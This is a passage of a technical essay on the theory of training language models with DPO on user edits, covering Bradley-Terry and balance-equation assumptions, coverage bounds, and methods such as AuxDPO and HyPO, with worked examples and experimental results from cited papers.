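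Kim and colleagues' analysis also gives a reason to use edits. They recommend adding better responses to the data because this extends the data's support into regions of high reward. Pairs sampled from a weak model may never reach those regions, however many a developer collects.

They also prove that a single DPO training step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the current policy implies, and lowers it if the response wins less often. At the start of training, the implied win rate is one half for every pair, because all log-ratios are zero. An edit that always wins should therefore become more likely and its original less likely, while responses absent from the data keep the same probability.

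This theorem leaves out how responses affect each other through shared parameters. When Kim and colleagues trained on one pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When they trained on many pairs, a large number of preferred responses became less likely. DPO's loss permits this because it constrains only the differences between responses' log-probabilities. How the individual probabilities move depends on the model and the optimiser as well as the loss.

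### A policy class that contains the optimum

The derivation of π* allows any probability distribution over responses. A real model can represent only some of these distributions, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. The error bound for DPO in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly assumes that the policy class can express the true reward and that a coverage condition holds.

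Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine what happens when the model can't represent the true reward. DPO then finds the reward that best fits the preference probabilities among those the model can represent, weighting each kind of pair by its frequency in the data. These weights can determine the outcome, although they make no difference in the end when the model can represent the true reward.

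Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}\,\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big)$$

At θ = 0, all three responses are equally likely. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely relative to the third. The implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0), up to a shared constant. Gopalan and colleagues assume a large β, which keeps the policy close to where it started. With β = 10 and only one kind of pair in the data, the results are as follows.

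| Pairs in the data | θ | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| First and third | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| First and second | −0.05 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 2.02 |
| Second and third | −0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 2.07 |

Within this class, the KL-regularised objective is highest at about θ = −0.05. Training on comparisons of the first and second responses leads to this value. Training on comparisons of the first and third makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward below its starting value. The policy in the last row overshoots the optimum, and the reward it gains by doing so is smaller than the added KL penalty.

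All the rows assume unlimited, accurate preference data and perfect optimisation, and the reference policy covers every response, giving each a probability of one third. The harm therefore comes entirely from a rigid model and an unfortunate choice of comparisons.

In an editing project, the editors make that choice. Suppose the first response is a light correction of a flawed answer, the second is a better answer that has a different structure and was never written down, and the third is the flawed answer itself. The data then contain only the harmful comparison. The result is worse if the correction always beats the flawed answer, because θ then grows without limit and the probability of the best response goes to zero at every β.

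A language model has billions of parameters, so it is much less rigid than this. It is hard to tell from a three-response example whether its remaining limits cause such reversals in practice.

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an extra number to the implicit reward of each response in the training set, so that the loss can fit rewards the policy can't express. A penalty restricts the extra numbers to combinations that would not change the best policy under the KL-regularised objective, at least near the starting point. In the example, such a combination adds the same amount to the first two responses and any amount to the third. Extra numbers of (2.5, 2.5, 1) and implicit rewards of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) add up to the true rewards of (2, 3, 1). θ is then −0.05, whichever pairs are frequent.

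In the AuxDPO experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from the benchmark itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The experiments do not isolate the cause of these large gains. AuxDPO's extra numbers can also absorb part of the margin that DPO would otherwise force on the policy, so some of the improvement may come from changing the policy less. None of the experiments used edited responses.

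### How edits strain each premise

| Premise | Strain from edited data | Fatal to the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reference probability | Edits can be extremely unlikely, but a softmax never gives them zero | No |
| Bradley-Terry preferences with finite gaps | The edit always beats its original, so no finite gap fits | Yes, if nothing in the data ever favours an original. Early stopping and IPO limit the damage |
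| Comparisons determine every reward gap | Each edit connects only to its own original, and most responses never appear | Yes for uniqueness: π* can remain a solution, but infinitely many other policies have the same loss. Ordinary preference pairs share this defect |
| The policy class contains π* | Editors determine which comparisons are frequent, and this can change the result | Possibly. It is fatal in the three-response example, and its size in large models is unknown |

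## Whether an edit counts as a preference

An editor produces the second text by changing the first, whereas an annotator chooses between two finished texts. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the editor's preference more reliable. An annotator may hesitate between a fluent translation and a faithful one, but a translator who corrects a machine's draft is trying to improve it.

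An edit shows which response should win. DPO also assumes that how often it wins depends on the gap between the two responses' rewards, as specified by the Bradley-Terry model. Misra and colleagues propose a theory of editing that produces win rates of this form.

### The balance equation

As before, q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user turns the draft y into y′. The cost of a draft, c(x, y), is the average edit distance between the draft and the user's version, which counts the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. The negative of this cost serves as the reward, so the optimal policy π* is proportional to π_ref(y | x) e^(−c(x,y)/β). The central assumption is the balance equation:

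$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

If y′ is three times as likely as y under π*, users who see y edit it into y′ three times as often as users who see y′ edit it into y.

The Bradley-Terry model follows in a few steps. The two texts can enter the data as a pair in two ways. Either the model writes y and the user edits it into y′, or the model writes y′ and the user edits it into y. The odds that y′ is the preferred text are the probability of the first event divided by that of the second, written here without the prompt x:

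$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\cdot\frac{q(y'\mid y)}{q(y\mid y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\cdot\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)}=e^{\,(c(y)-c(y'))/\beta}$$

The balance equation gives the first equality and the formula for π* gives the second. The win rate is therefore σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′))/β), a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is −c/β.

Dividing the reward gap by β makes an editor's choices more one-sided than an ordinary rater's when β is below 1. In the earlier three-response example, C had a reward 0.3 higher than B, and β was 0.1. Ordinary raters would prefer C 57% of the time, but an editor who obeys the balance equation makes C the winner 95% of the time. Misra and colleagues account for this in their proof by leaving β out of the DPO loss, so the fitted margin is 3 nats, as under π*. With the standard loss and β = 0.1, fitting the same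 win rate would take a margin of 30 nats. Their experiments used the standard loss, with β at 0.1 or 0.5.

A second assumption concerns how far a single edit can go. Let y* be the most likely response under π*. Whatever the draft, the user must turn it into y* with a probability of at least γ, which is above zero. Misra and colleagues then prove that one round of editing brings any policy closer to π*:

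$$\|q\circ\pi-\pi^*\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\le(1-\gamma)\,\|\pi-\pi^*\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

q∘π is the distribution of texts after the policy π has written a draft and the user has edited it once. TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. The proof first shows that editing leaves π* unchanged, because the balance equation makes drafting x from π* and editing it into y as likely as drafting y and editing it into x. The user also edits every draft into the same text, y*, with probability at least γ, and this shared probability cancels in the difference between two policies after editing. With γ = 0.2, ten rounds of editing reduce the distance to at most 11% of its starting value.

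### Editors who do not fit the equation

Consider an editor who corrects a wrong number and would never put it back. The reverse edit has probability zero, so the left side of the balance equation is a division by zero. Multiplying out does not help:

$$q(y'\mid x,y)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x,y')\,\pi^*(y'\mid x)$$

If an editor only improves text, the left side is positive and the right side is zero, so the derivation fails. The win rate is then 1, which no finite reward gap can produce. Berger and colleagues treat edits as deterministic preferences of this kind, so they chose IPO over DPO.

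The balance equation has a further problem with improbable edits. Because π* contains π_ref as a factor, the equation makes the editor's behaviour depend on the model's probabilities, which real editors have no reason to follow. In the 200-token answer, the editor replaced five tokens with rare ones, making the text 56 nats less likely under the reference policy. If the editor always makes this correction and then leaves the text alone, the draft has a cost of 5/200 = 0.025 per token and the edited text has a cost of zero. At β = 0.1, this difference adds only 0.25 nats in the edit's favour, so the equation requires the editor to undo the correction about 10^24 times as often as to make it. Since no probability exceeds one, the editor could make the correction at most once in 10^24 attempts, which contradicts the assumption that the editor always makes it. β would have to be below 0.00045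 for the correction to be even as likely as its reversal.

A user who makes partial edits, changing one thing at a time, can still satisfy the equation, provided each change is also reversible at the right rate. The Bradley-Terry derivation then holds. But a user who fixes one fault per pass cannot turn a draft with five faults into y* in a single step, so γ is zero and the contraction lemma does not guarantee any progress.

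Edits of taste fit the equation best. Some users make a formal email casual and others make a casual one formal, so pooled data contains edits in both directions and the win rate is below 1. A single user who always prefers casual emails is still a one-way editor. Even with pooled data, one value of β has to fit the edit rates and edit distances of every pair of texts. The product of the edit probabilities around any loop must also be the same in both directions, so the equation fails for a group that tends to turn prose into lists, lists into tables and tables back into prose.

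Misra and colleagues give an example that satisfies all their conditions, which proves that the conditions are consistent. However, the editor in the example chooses the final text with the same probabilities whatever the draft was, so the editor is really writing a new answer each time. The example's π* also has no π_ref factor, as if the reference policy were uniform.

Unedited drafts satisfy the equation, since both sides equal 1, but they give DPO no training signal. The preferred and rejected responses are identical, so the margin is always zero and the loss has no gradient. In Berger and colleagues' English-to-Russian data, translators had left 56.7% of the training examples unchanged. Fine-tuning on the final texts would use this approval, but DPO would not.

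### Bounds for three ways to learn

A developer can train a model on the same log of drafts and edits by fine-tuning on the edited texts, running DPO on the pairs, or using edit distance as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues bound how far each resulting policy falls short of π* on the KL-regularised objective. In the bounds, n is the number of examples, ε the permitted shortfall, δ the permitted probability of failure and |Π| the number of policies under consideration.

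Fine-tuning needs about log(|Π|/δ)/ε² examples, but an extra error remains however many there are, because the model learns to imitate q∘π_ref, the distribution of texts after one round of editing, which may still be far from π*. If π_ref starts at a total variation distance of 0.5 from π* and γ is 0.2, fine-tuning is guaranteed only to bring the model within 0.4 of π*, even with unlimited data. The extra error is smaller the closer edits usually come to the best response.

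DPO has no such remainder. To reach a shortfall of ε it is sufficient to have

$$n\;\ge\;\Omega\!\left(\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(-V_{\max})^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where Ω hides a constant and C measures how well the pairs cover the responses that other policies would produce. V_max limits how far the policies may move, since β times any response's log-ratio can be at most V_max/2. σ′ is the slope of the logistic function.

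The slope appears because DPO infers reward gaps from win rates, which barely change when gaps are large. A gap of 6 corresponds to about one loss in 400 comparisons and a gap of 7 to about one in 1,100, so distinguishing them takes a lot of data. For large V_max, the slope is roughly e^(−V_max), and its inverse square grows roughly as e^(2V_max). The inverse square is 16 at V_max = 0 and about 102,000 at V_max = 5.76.

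The number 5.76 is β = 0.1 times 57.6 nats, the total surprisal of the five rare tokens in the earlier example. A policy that learned to write those tokens almost every time would have a log-ratio of up to 57.6 on the edited response. The theorem allows only V_max/2 for each response, so V_max would have to be 11.52, which makes the factor about ten billion. The version in the paper's appendix gives an even larger factor. It leaves β out of the loss, so the slope is σ′(2V_max/β), and at V_max = 5.76 and β = 0.1 the factor is about 10^100. The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, so DPO may succeed with far fewer, but for surprising edits that number is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

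The proof also has a gap that affects partial edits. It treats the actual pairs as if the model drew the draft from π_ref and the editor independently drew the final text from π*. Given the balance equation, this is correct only if q(y′ | x, y) = π*(y′ | x), meaning that the editor ignores the draft. Defining C over the actual pairs would repair the proof, but C could then be much larger, because a draft and its light correction provide little information about other responses.

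Learning from cost does not use the balance equation. The developer trains a cost model to predict how much a user will edit a draft, then searches for a policy with low predicted cost and a small KL penalty. To be cautious, the analysis assumes the highest cost consistent with the data. The number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the cost model and with the average of (π*/π_ref)² over the reference policy's outputs. That average is 3.5 in the three-response example. It would be about 29,000 if the reference policy gave C a probability of one in a million and π* still gave it 0.17.

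This method is attractive if off-policy text is a concern, because it uses the edited response only to measure the cost of the draft, which the model wrote itself. Misra and colleagues did not test the method because the cautious cost estimate is hard to compute.

Edit distance is also a crude measure of quality. Correcting a wrong dose in a medical answer may change only one token, while adjusting the tone throughout changes hundreds. If a user gives up on a hopeless draft and leaves it unedited, its edit distance is zero.

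### A theory that needs only an improvement

Coactive learning is an older theory with a much weaker requirement. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, describe a system that presents a result and receives a somewhat better one from the user. Let U be the user's unknown utility, y the system's result, ȳ the user's version and y* the best possible result. Feedback is α-informative if

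$$U(\bar y)-U(y)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\big(U(y^*)-U(y)\big)-\xi$$

With α = 0.1 and ξ = 0, each correction closes at least a tenth of the gap to the best result. The term ξ allows for corrections that help less or do harm. The definition covers one-way and partial edits, and nobody has to specify how often a user would reverse a change.

For a utility that is linear in known features, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that a simple algorithm's average shortfall after T rounds is at most the average ξ divided by α, plus a term proportional to 1/(α√T). Learning is slower when edits make only small improvements, and harmful edits leave an error that more rounds don't remove. To see how often corrections are improvements, they used records of 16 students answering questions with Google. They moved the results that a student had clicked to the top of the list and used human assessors' judgements to compare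 the new ranking with the original. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, and in most of the ties the ranking had not changed. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about text edits, which are much more deliberate than clicks.

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any method that learns to rank pairs. The model always presents the response it ranks highest, so an edit that improves that response reveals a ranking mistake. A learner that makes few serious ranking mistakes must therefore soon present responses that leave little room for improvement. The guarantee depends on how few mistakes the ranking method makes, and nobody has a comparable bound on those mistakes for a large neural network. Tucker and colleagues use DPO to learn the ranking, with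 drafts from the current policy, and report faster learning than from ordinary comparisons on three tasks. The coactive theory justifies treating one-way edits as preferences, but it does not fix DPO's equivalence proof.

The coactive argument requires fresh drafts. They also matter in the balance theory, which assumes that π_ref wrote the draft. If another system μ wrote it, μ replaces π_ref in the odds above, and the correct loss would use μ as the reference policy.

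Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied this situation in Amazon's translation service. Human translators had corrected an older system's output, and a stronger 120-billion-parameter model had since replaced that system. The corrections improved on the old drafts but stayed close to them, so they were mostly worse than the new model's own translations. They were still better in a few respects, such as using the conversational vocabulary that the company's style guide requires.

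In English-to-Hindi translation, DPO lowered the share of passages that passed all seven quality checks by 0.4 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. Fine-tuning on the corrections raised the share by 1.8 points. It rose by 14.9 points with a method that tends to lower the probability of both responses, protects the new model's own answer and penalises changes token by token, although accuracy alone fell by 5.4 points. The preferences were correct whenever the translator had improved the draft, but they compared two texts that the new model was unlikely to write.

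### Experiments with simulated users

Misra and colleagues took their two writing tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). An assistant summarises documents or writes emails from notes, and a simulated user edits the results to suit a hidden preference that depends on the type of document. For example, the user wants summaries of encyclopaedia articles to be short bullet points. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a description of the preference from past edits and add it to later prompts. They did not fine-tune the assistant, partly because training a model for every user is expensive.

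Over 200 rounds, the method reduced the total edit distance from 48,269 to 32,974 tokens for summaries and from 31,103 to as little as 8,391 for emails. With the true preference in the prompt, the totals were 6,573 for summaries and 1,851 for emails. In a small check, three people edited 20 outputs from the method and from the version with the true preference. They left 60% of the method's outputs unchanged, compared with 77% for the other version.

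Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-4 always changed a response when asked to edit it directly, even if the response already satisfied the preference. They therefore had GPT-4 first decide whether an edit was needed. Without such a step, a model's edit is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the draft.

Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the assistant and used Qwen 3 32B as the user. A strong user applied every part of the hidden preference when editing, while a weak user applied a random subset. For each kind of user, they collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails with edits. They tested every model on 200 new documents per task, always with the strong user, and repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the assistant's response, so lower is better. The value can exceed 1 because users may insert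 more text than the response contained.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

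Fine-tuning on summaries worked much better with the strong user's edits than with the weak user's. This agrees with the bound for fine-tuning, although the figure of 0.93 varied a lot between seeds. On emails the difference was small. DPO did well on emails with either user's edits, but on summaries it did worse with the strong user's edits than with no training. DPO's bound gives no reason to expect the more thorough edits to do more harm.

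Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries. On emails, it matched DPO when trained on the strong user's edits and did worse than DPO when trained on the weak user's. The last row comes from an algorithm that tries the three trained models during the 200 rounds and increasingly picks the one whose responses need the least editing. It avoided the worst failures, but its responses needed extra editing while it tried the worse models. The broad pattern was the same when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the test user. After training on the strong user's edits, the cost on summaries was then 0.97 for DPO and 0.18 for the two losses together.

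Misra and colleagues calculated these figures, including DPO's cost of 1.08, after cutting off repetitive responses. Models trained with DPO, alone or together with the fine-tuning loss, tended to repeat text until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens, whatever settings the researchers tried. The researchers therefore cut off any response once it began repeating 200 consecutive characters, and for fairness applied the same rule to all methods. The way they chose the settings may have contributed to the repetition, because they picked the models that gave the highest probability to 200 held-out edits. This test doesn't require a model to generate a response, so it can miss a model that fails to stop.

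Misra and colleagues' experiments do not test the balance equation either. One could easily do this by giving the simulated user its own edited texts as new drafts and counting how often it restores the original wording. A user who follows a fixed list of preferences would probably rarely restore it.

Berger and colleagues also found that edits work best when a model both imitates them and learns to prefer them to the drafts. They trained a translation model on professional corrections of other systems' output and scored it with XCOMET-XXL, an automatic quality measure. For English to Russian, the score was 65.1 before training, 72.9 after preference training (IPO) alone, 93.6 after fine-tuning alone and 94.4 after fine-tuning followed by IPO. Most of the gain came from learning the task, because the untrained model had often translated the instruction and ignored the source text. For English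 to German, which the model could already translate, the scores in the same order were 94.8, 97.2, 97.0 and 97.5. Berger and colleagues explain that preference training only re-ranks responses, so a draft and correction that are both unlikely at the start can both remain unlikely.

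## What a fixed set of edits leaves unconstrained

The DPO loss does not constrain how a policy distributes probability among responses outside the data. How much harm this can do depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses a trained policy might produce.

### Three coverage conditions

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage against the reference policy, which they assume wrote the data. Their strictest condition is global coverage:

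$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi,\text{ prompt }x\text{ and response }y$$

"Every policy" includes one that always gives the same response, so C_glo is at least one divided by the probability of the least likely response. In the earlier example, π_ref gave A a probability of 0.50, B 0.49 and C 0.01, so C_glo is 100. If response length is capped, any softmax model meets the condition, but the constant is too large to be useful. The earlier 200-token answer had a log probability of −60, which makes C_glo at least 10^26.

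Coverage within a KL ball requires the same bound only of policies near the reference:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\varepsilon}\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ with }\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\varepsilon$$

If the limit ε is 0.45 nats, C's probability can rise from 0.01 to at most about 0.21, so C_ε is about 21. This constant can be huge too, because reverse KL multiplies each log-ratio by the response's probability under the policy. Song and colleagues note that the ratio can reach roughly e^(ε/π(y|x)). A policy within 1 nat of the reference can therefore give 1% of its probability to a response that is 10^43 times less likely under π_ref.

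The weakest condition concerns a single policy, the one that training should match. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define its coverage as

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is 3.5 for the optimal policy in the three-response example, which gives C a probability of 0.17, and 100 for a policy that always answers C.

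### A close fit with infinite divergence

Song and colleagues show that DPO can learn rewards almost perfectly on the reference policy's responses and still produce a policy infinitely far from it. They assume that the error is small on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z-r^*(y)\Big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

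Here r* is the true reward and β log Z is a constant shift. This assumption is generous because comparisons never determine the absolute level of a reward.

Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. Suppose β = 0.1, the first two responses have true rewards of 0.1 and 0, and DPO's implicit rewards for both are too low by 0.01. Then ε_DPO is 0.0001.

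| Policy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| π* | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.662 | 0.243 | 0.095 |

The odds of the first response against the second are the same in the last two rows, so both policies minimise the DPO loss. The probability missing from those two responses goes to the third, the only other response. Because π_ref gives that response zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite and the KL-regularised objective is minus infinity. A smaller β moves more probability to the third response. At β = 0.01, the same error of 0.01 would move 63% of it. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

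A softmax never gives an exact zero, so for a real model the divergence would be large instead of infinite. If π_ref gave the third response a probability of 10^−50, the reverse KL would be 10.7 nats, compared with 0.11 for π*. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 1.07, over ten times the largest reward in the example.

Another of their constructions involves no zero probabilities. Suppose one response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and an implicit reward that is too high by 10, while every other implicit reward is right. The mean squared error is only 0.01. But at β = 0.1, the error multiplies that response's probability by e^100 before normalisation, so that response ends up with nearly all the probability. The forward KL is about 91 nats. A data set of a thousand pairs sampled from π_ref would most likely not contain this response.

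### One pair and a free response

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a simpler construction. The reference policy again produces the first two responses half the time each and never the third. The data contain one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the trained policy gives them probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

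This is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive. DPO can therefore end with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, in which case the model would give the response nobody evaluated 90% of the time. The only solution to the KL-regularised objective here is to always give the first response.

Song and colleagues object that earlier counterexamples of this kind assume one response in a pair is always preferred, which implies an unbounded reward. The objection is fair for ordinary ratings, but edited data usually have a fixed winner, so the example by Xu and colleagues describes them better than the milder example does.

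Zeng and colleagues extend the example to any split between the first and third responses and advise against using DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. They trace the problem to DPO's derivation, which starts by requiring that the reward fit the preferences and that the policy be optimal for that reward. The final DPO loss drops the second requirement, so it allows more solutions than reinforcement learning does.

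This explanation is less convincing for a softmax model. If π_ref gives every response a positive probability, every softmax policy is optimal for some reward, namely its own implicit reward, so the dropped requirement excludes nothing. In the version with 10^−50, a separate reward model would lead to the same bad policy if it scored the third response about 11 points above the others, whereas the true rewards of the first two differ by only 0.1. The older recipe is safer mainly because reward models rarely give such extreme scores and developers can clip the scores if they do.

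Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using only some of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also scored unseen responses too high, but PPO, which applied a KL penalty to its own samples, still learned the optimal policy.

### What the coverage theorems guarantee

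If global coverage holds, Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most of order

$$C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}}$$

The bound holds because DPO's reward error is small on the reference policy's responses, and no other policy produces any response more than C_glo times as often as the reference policy does. If C_glo is 100 and the typical error is 0.01, the bound is about 1, but if C_glo is 10^26, the bound is too large to be useful. The theorem therefore identifies the condition DPO needs but gives no practical guarantee for long text.

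For online methods, which train on fresh samples from the current policy, the theorem needs less coverage but adds a condition on rewards. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′, the resulting policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The optimal policy's log-ratio to the reference policy is r/β − log Z, and the KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over the optimal policy's responses. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the average of r/β over the reference policy's responses. The KL divergence is therefore no more than the average of r/β over the optimal policy's responses minus its average over the reference policy's responses. Bounded scores limit that difference. With scores between −0.5 and 0.5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats.

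The online shortfall is then of order C_ε √ε_reward, where ε is this KL limit and ε_reward is the reward model's mean squared error. C_ε is never larger than C_glo, so the bound is never worse than DPO's. It may not be much better, because a KL limit of 10 nats still allows policies with enormous probability ratios. The theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum, which real training runs only approximate. The more certain difference is that bounded scores limit the reverse KL of online methods but not of DPO. This is the opposite of the complaint that the KL penalty keeps DPO within the reference policy's support.

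### Applying the results to edits

These theorems do not directly cover edited data, because they assume that π_ref wrote both responses in a pair independently, which is not true of a draft and its edit. Applying them to edits therefore requires an inference, though a small one. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, note that when another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage should replace the reference policy's in their bound.

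For edits, a natural replacement is an even mixture of drafts and final texts:

$$\mu=\tfrac12\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\tfrac12\,(q\circ\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here q∘π_ref is again the distribution of texts after one round of editing. Suppose that in the three-response example the editor turns half of all A and B drafts into C, and that half of the data still come from the model. C then makes up 26% of the data, up from 1%. The global constant falls from 100 to 3.9, and the coverage of π* improves from 3.5 to about 1.0, the best possible value. Because the model's samples are still half of the data, edits can at most double any probability ratio. By this measure, edits are excellent data, because they add coverage where the model's own samples are scarcest.

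The example understates the problem, because C is one of only three responses. A real project has perhaps one edit per prompt, which covers one good response among a practically unlimited number of alternatives. In the pair about Paris restaurants, the edit changes the number of restaurants in Paris from two to three, out of five. The pair provides no evidence against an answer of four, or against one that gives the right number and then repeats it until the token limit.

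More edits of the same draft would add good responses but few bad ones, because editors don't write answers they consider poor. Samples from the current model are a better source of bad responses. If the model has started to drift towards one, its samples will eventually include it.

### How models fill the gaps

Training a neural network on one response also changes the probabilities of others, including good responses outside the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 survey, argues that good responses outside the data receive no gradient signal from offline training, which would be right if every response had its own parameters. Because responses share parameters, the question is whether training changes the probabilities of these unseen responses in the right direction.

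Song and colleagues tested both situations on small artificial problems. In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and 10,000 preference pairs covered only half of the responses, excluding the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best response more likely, because its features gave enough information about its reward. In the second, 500 responses shared no features, and the pairs again covered half. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the pairs gave no evidence about the quality of those responses. A language model lies somewhere between these extremes, and it is hard to say where for any particular kind of edit.

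Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on language models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on the same preferences, once with DPO and once as a separate reward model, and measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher reward. On held-out data from the same source, the two were about equal, with the separate model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On data from other sources, the separate model was ahead in over 90%. Across the five settings with a distribution shift, they report that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

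Those data sets differed in both prompts and responses. To test the effect of new responses alone, Lin and colleagues kept to held-out prompts from the training data set. Versions of Llama-3-8B wrote new answers to them, and GPT-4 compared the answers. The implicit reward again did worse than the separate reward model. Training on edits leads to a similar situation, in which the model has to rank answers that neither its old version nor the editor wrote.

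The difference also affected later training. Gemma-2B, a small open model, was trained with DPO and then for two more rounds on new responses, labelled by either the separate reward model or the implicit reward. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after the first DPO run. It rose to 13.9% with the separate reward model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

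A difference of a few points of accuracy is much smaller than the failures in the constructed examples. But the test used ordinary answers from capable models, and average accuracy on these would hardly change if the implicit reward were very wrong about one rare, degenerate response. The preferences also did not come from edits, so the test did not measure how well a model generalises from corrections.

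### Penalising fresh samples

Song and colleagues propose to keep the stored pairs and add the missing KL penalty explicitly. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The DPO term uses the stored pairs. For the KL term, the trainer samples new responses to the prompts from the current policy and computes their log-ratios. Nobody has to label these responses, so the method is attractive for an editing project, where new human corrections would be expensive. The constant λ sets the strength of the extra penalty.

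In the example by Xu and colleagues, the KL penalty is lower for the better policy even when the DPO loss is the same. If the reference model's zero probability is replaced with 10^−50, the policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 has a reverse KL of about 103 nats, compared with 0.69 for a policy that always gives the first response. However, the penalty depends on sampling from the model, so a bad response can affect it only once the model has begun to produce that response.

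Song and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR, a data set of summaries of Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to judge win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in KL is far larger than the variation between the three training runs. The smaller model's gain in win rate is less certain, since results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. A KL of 27 nats is still substantial for summaries of at most 53 tokens, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not stop it. Over five passes through the data, the larger model's KL also stayed lower with HyPO than with DPO.

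On general chat, HyPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO had an additional length penalty in this experiment, so the KL term may not account for all of the difference.

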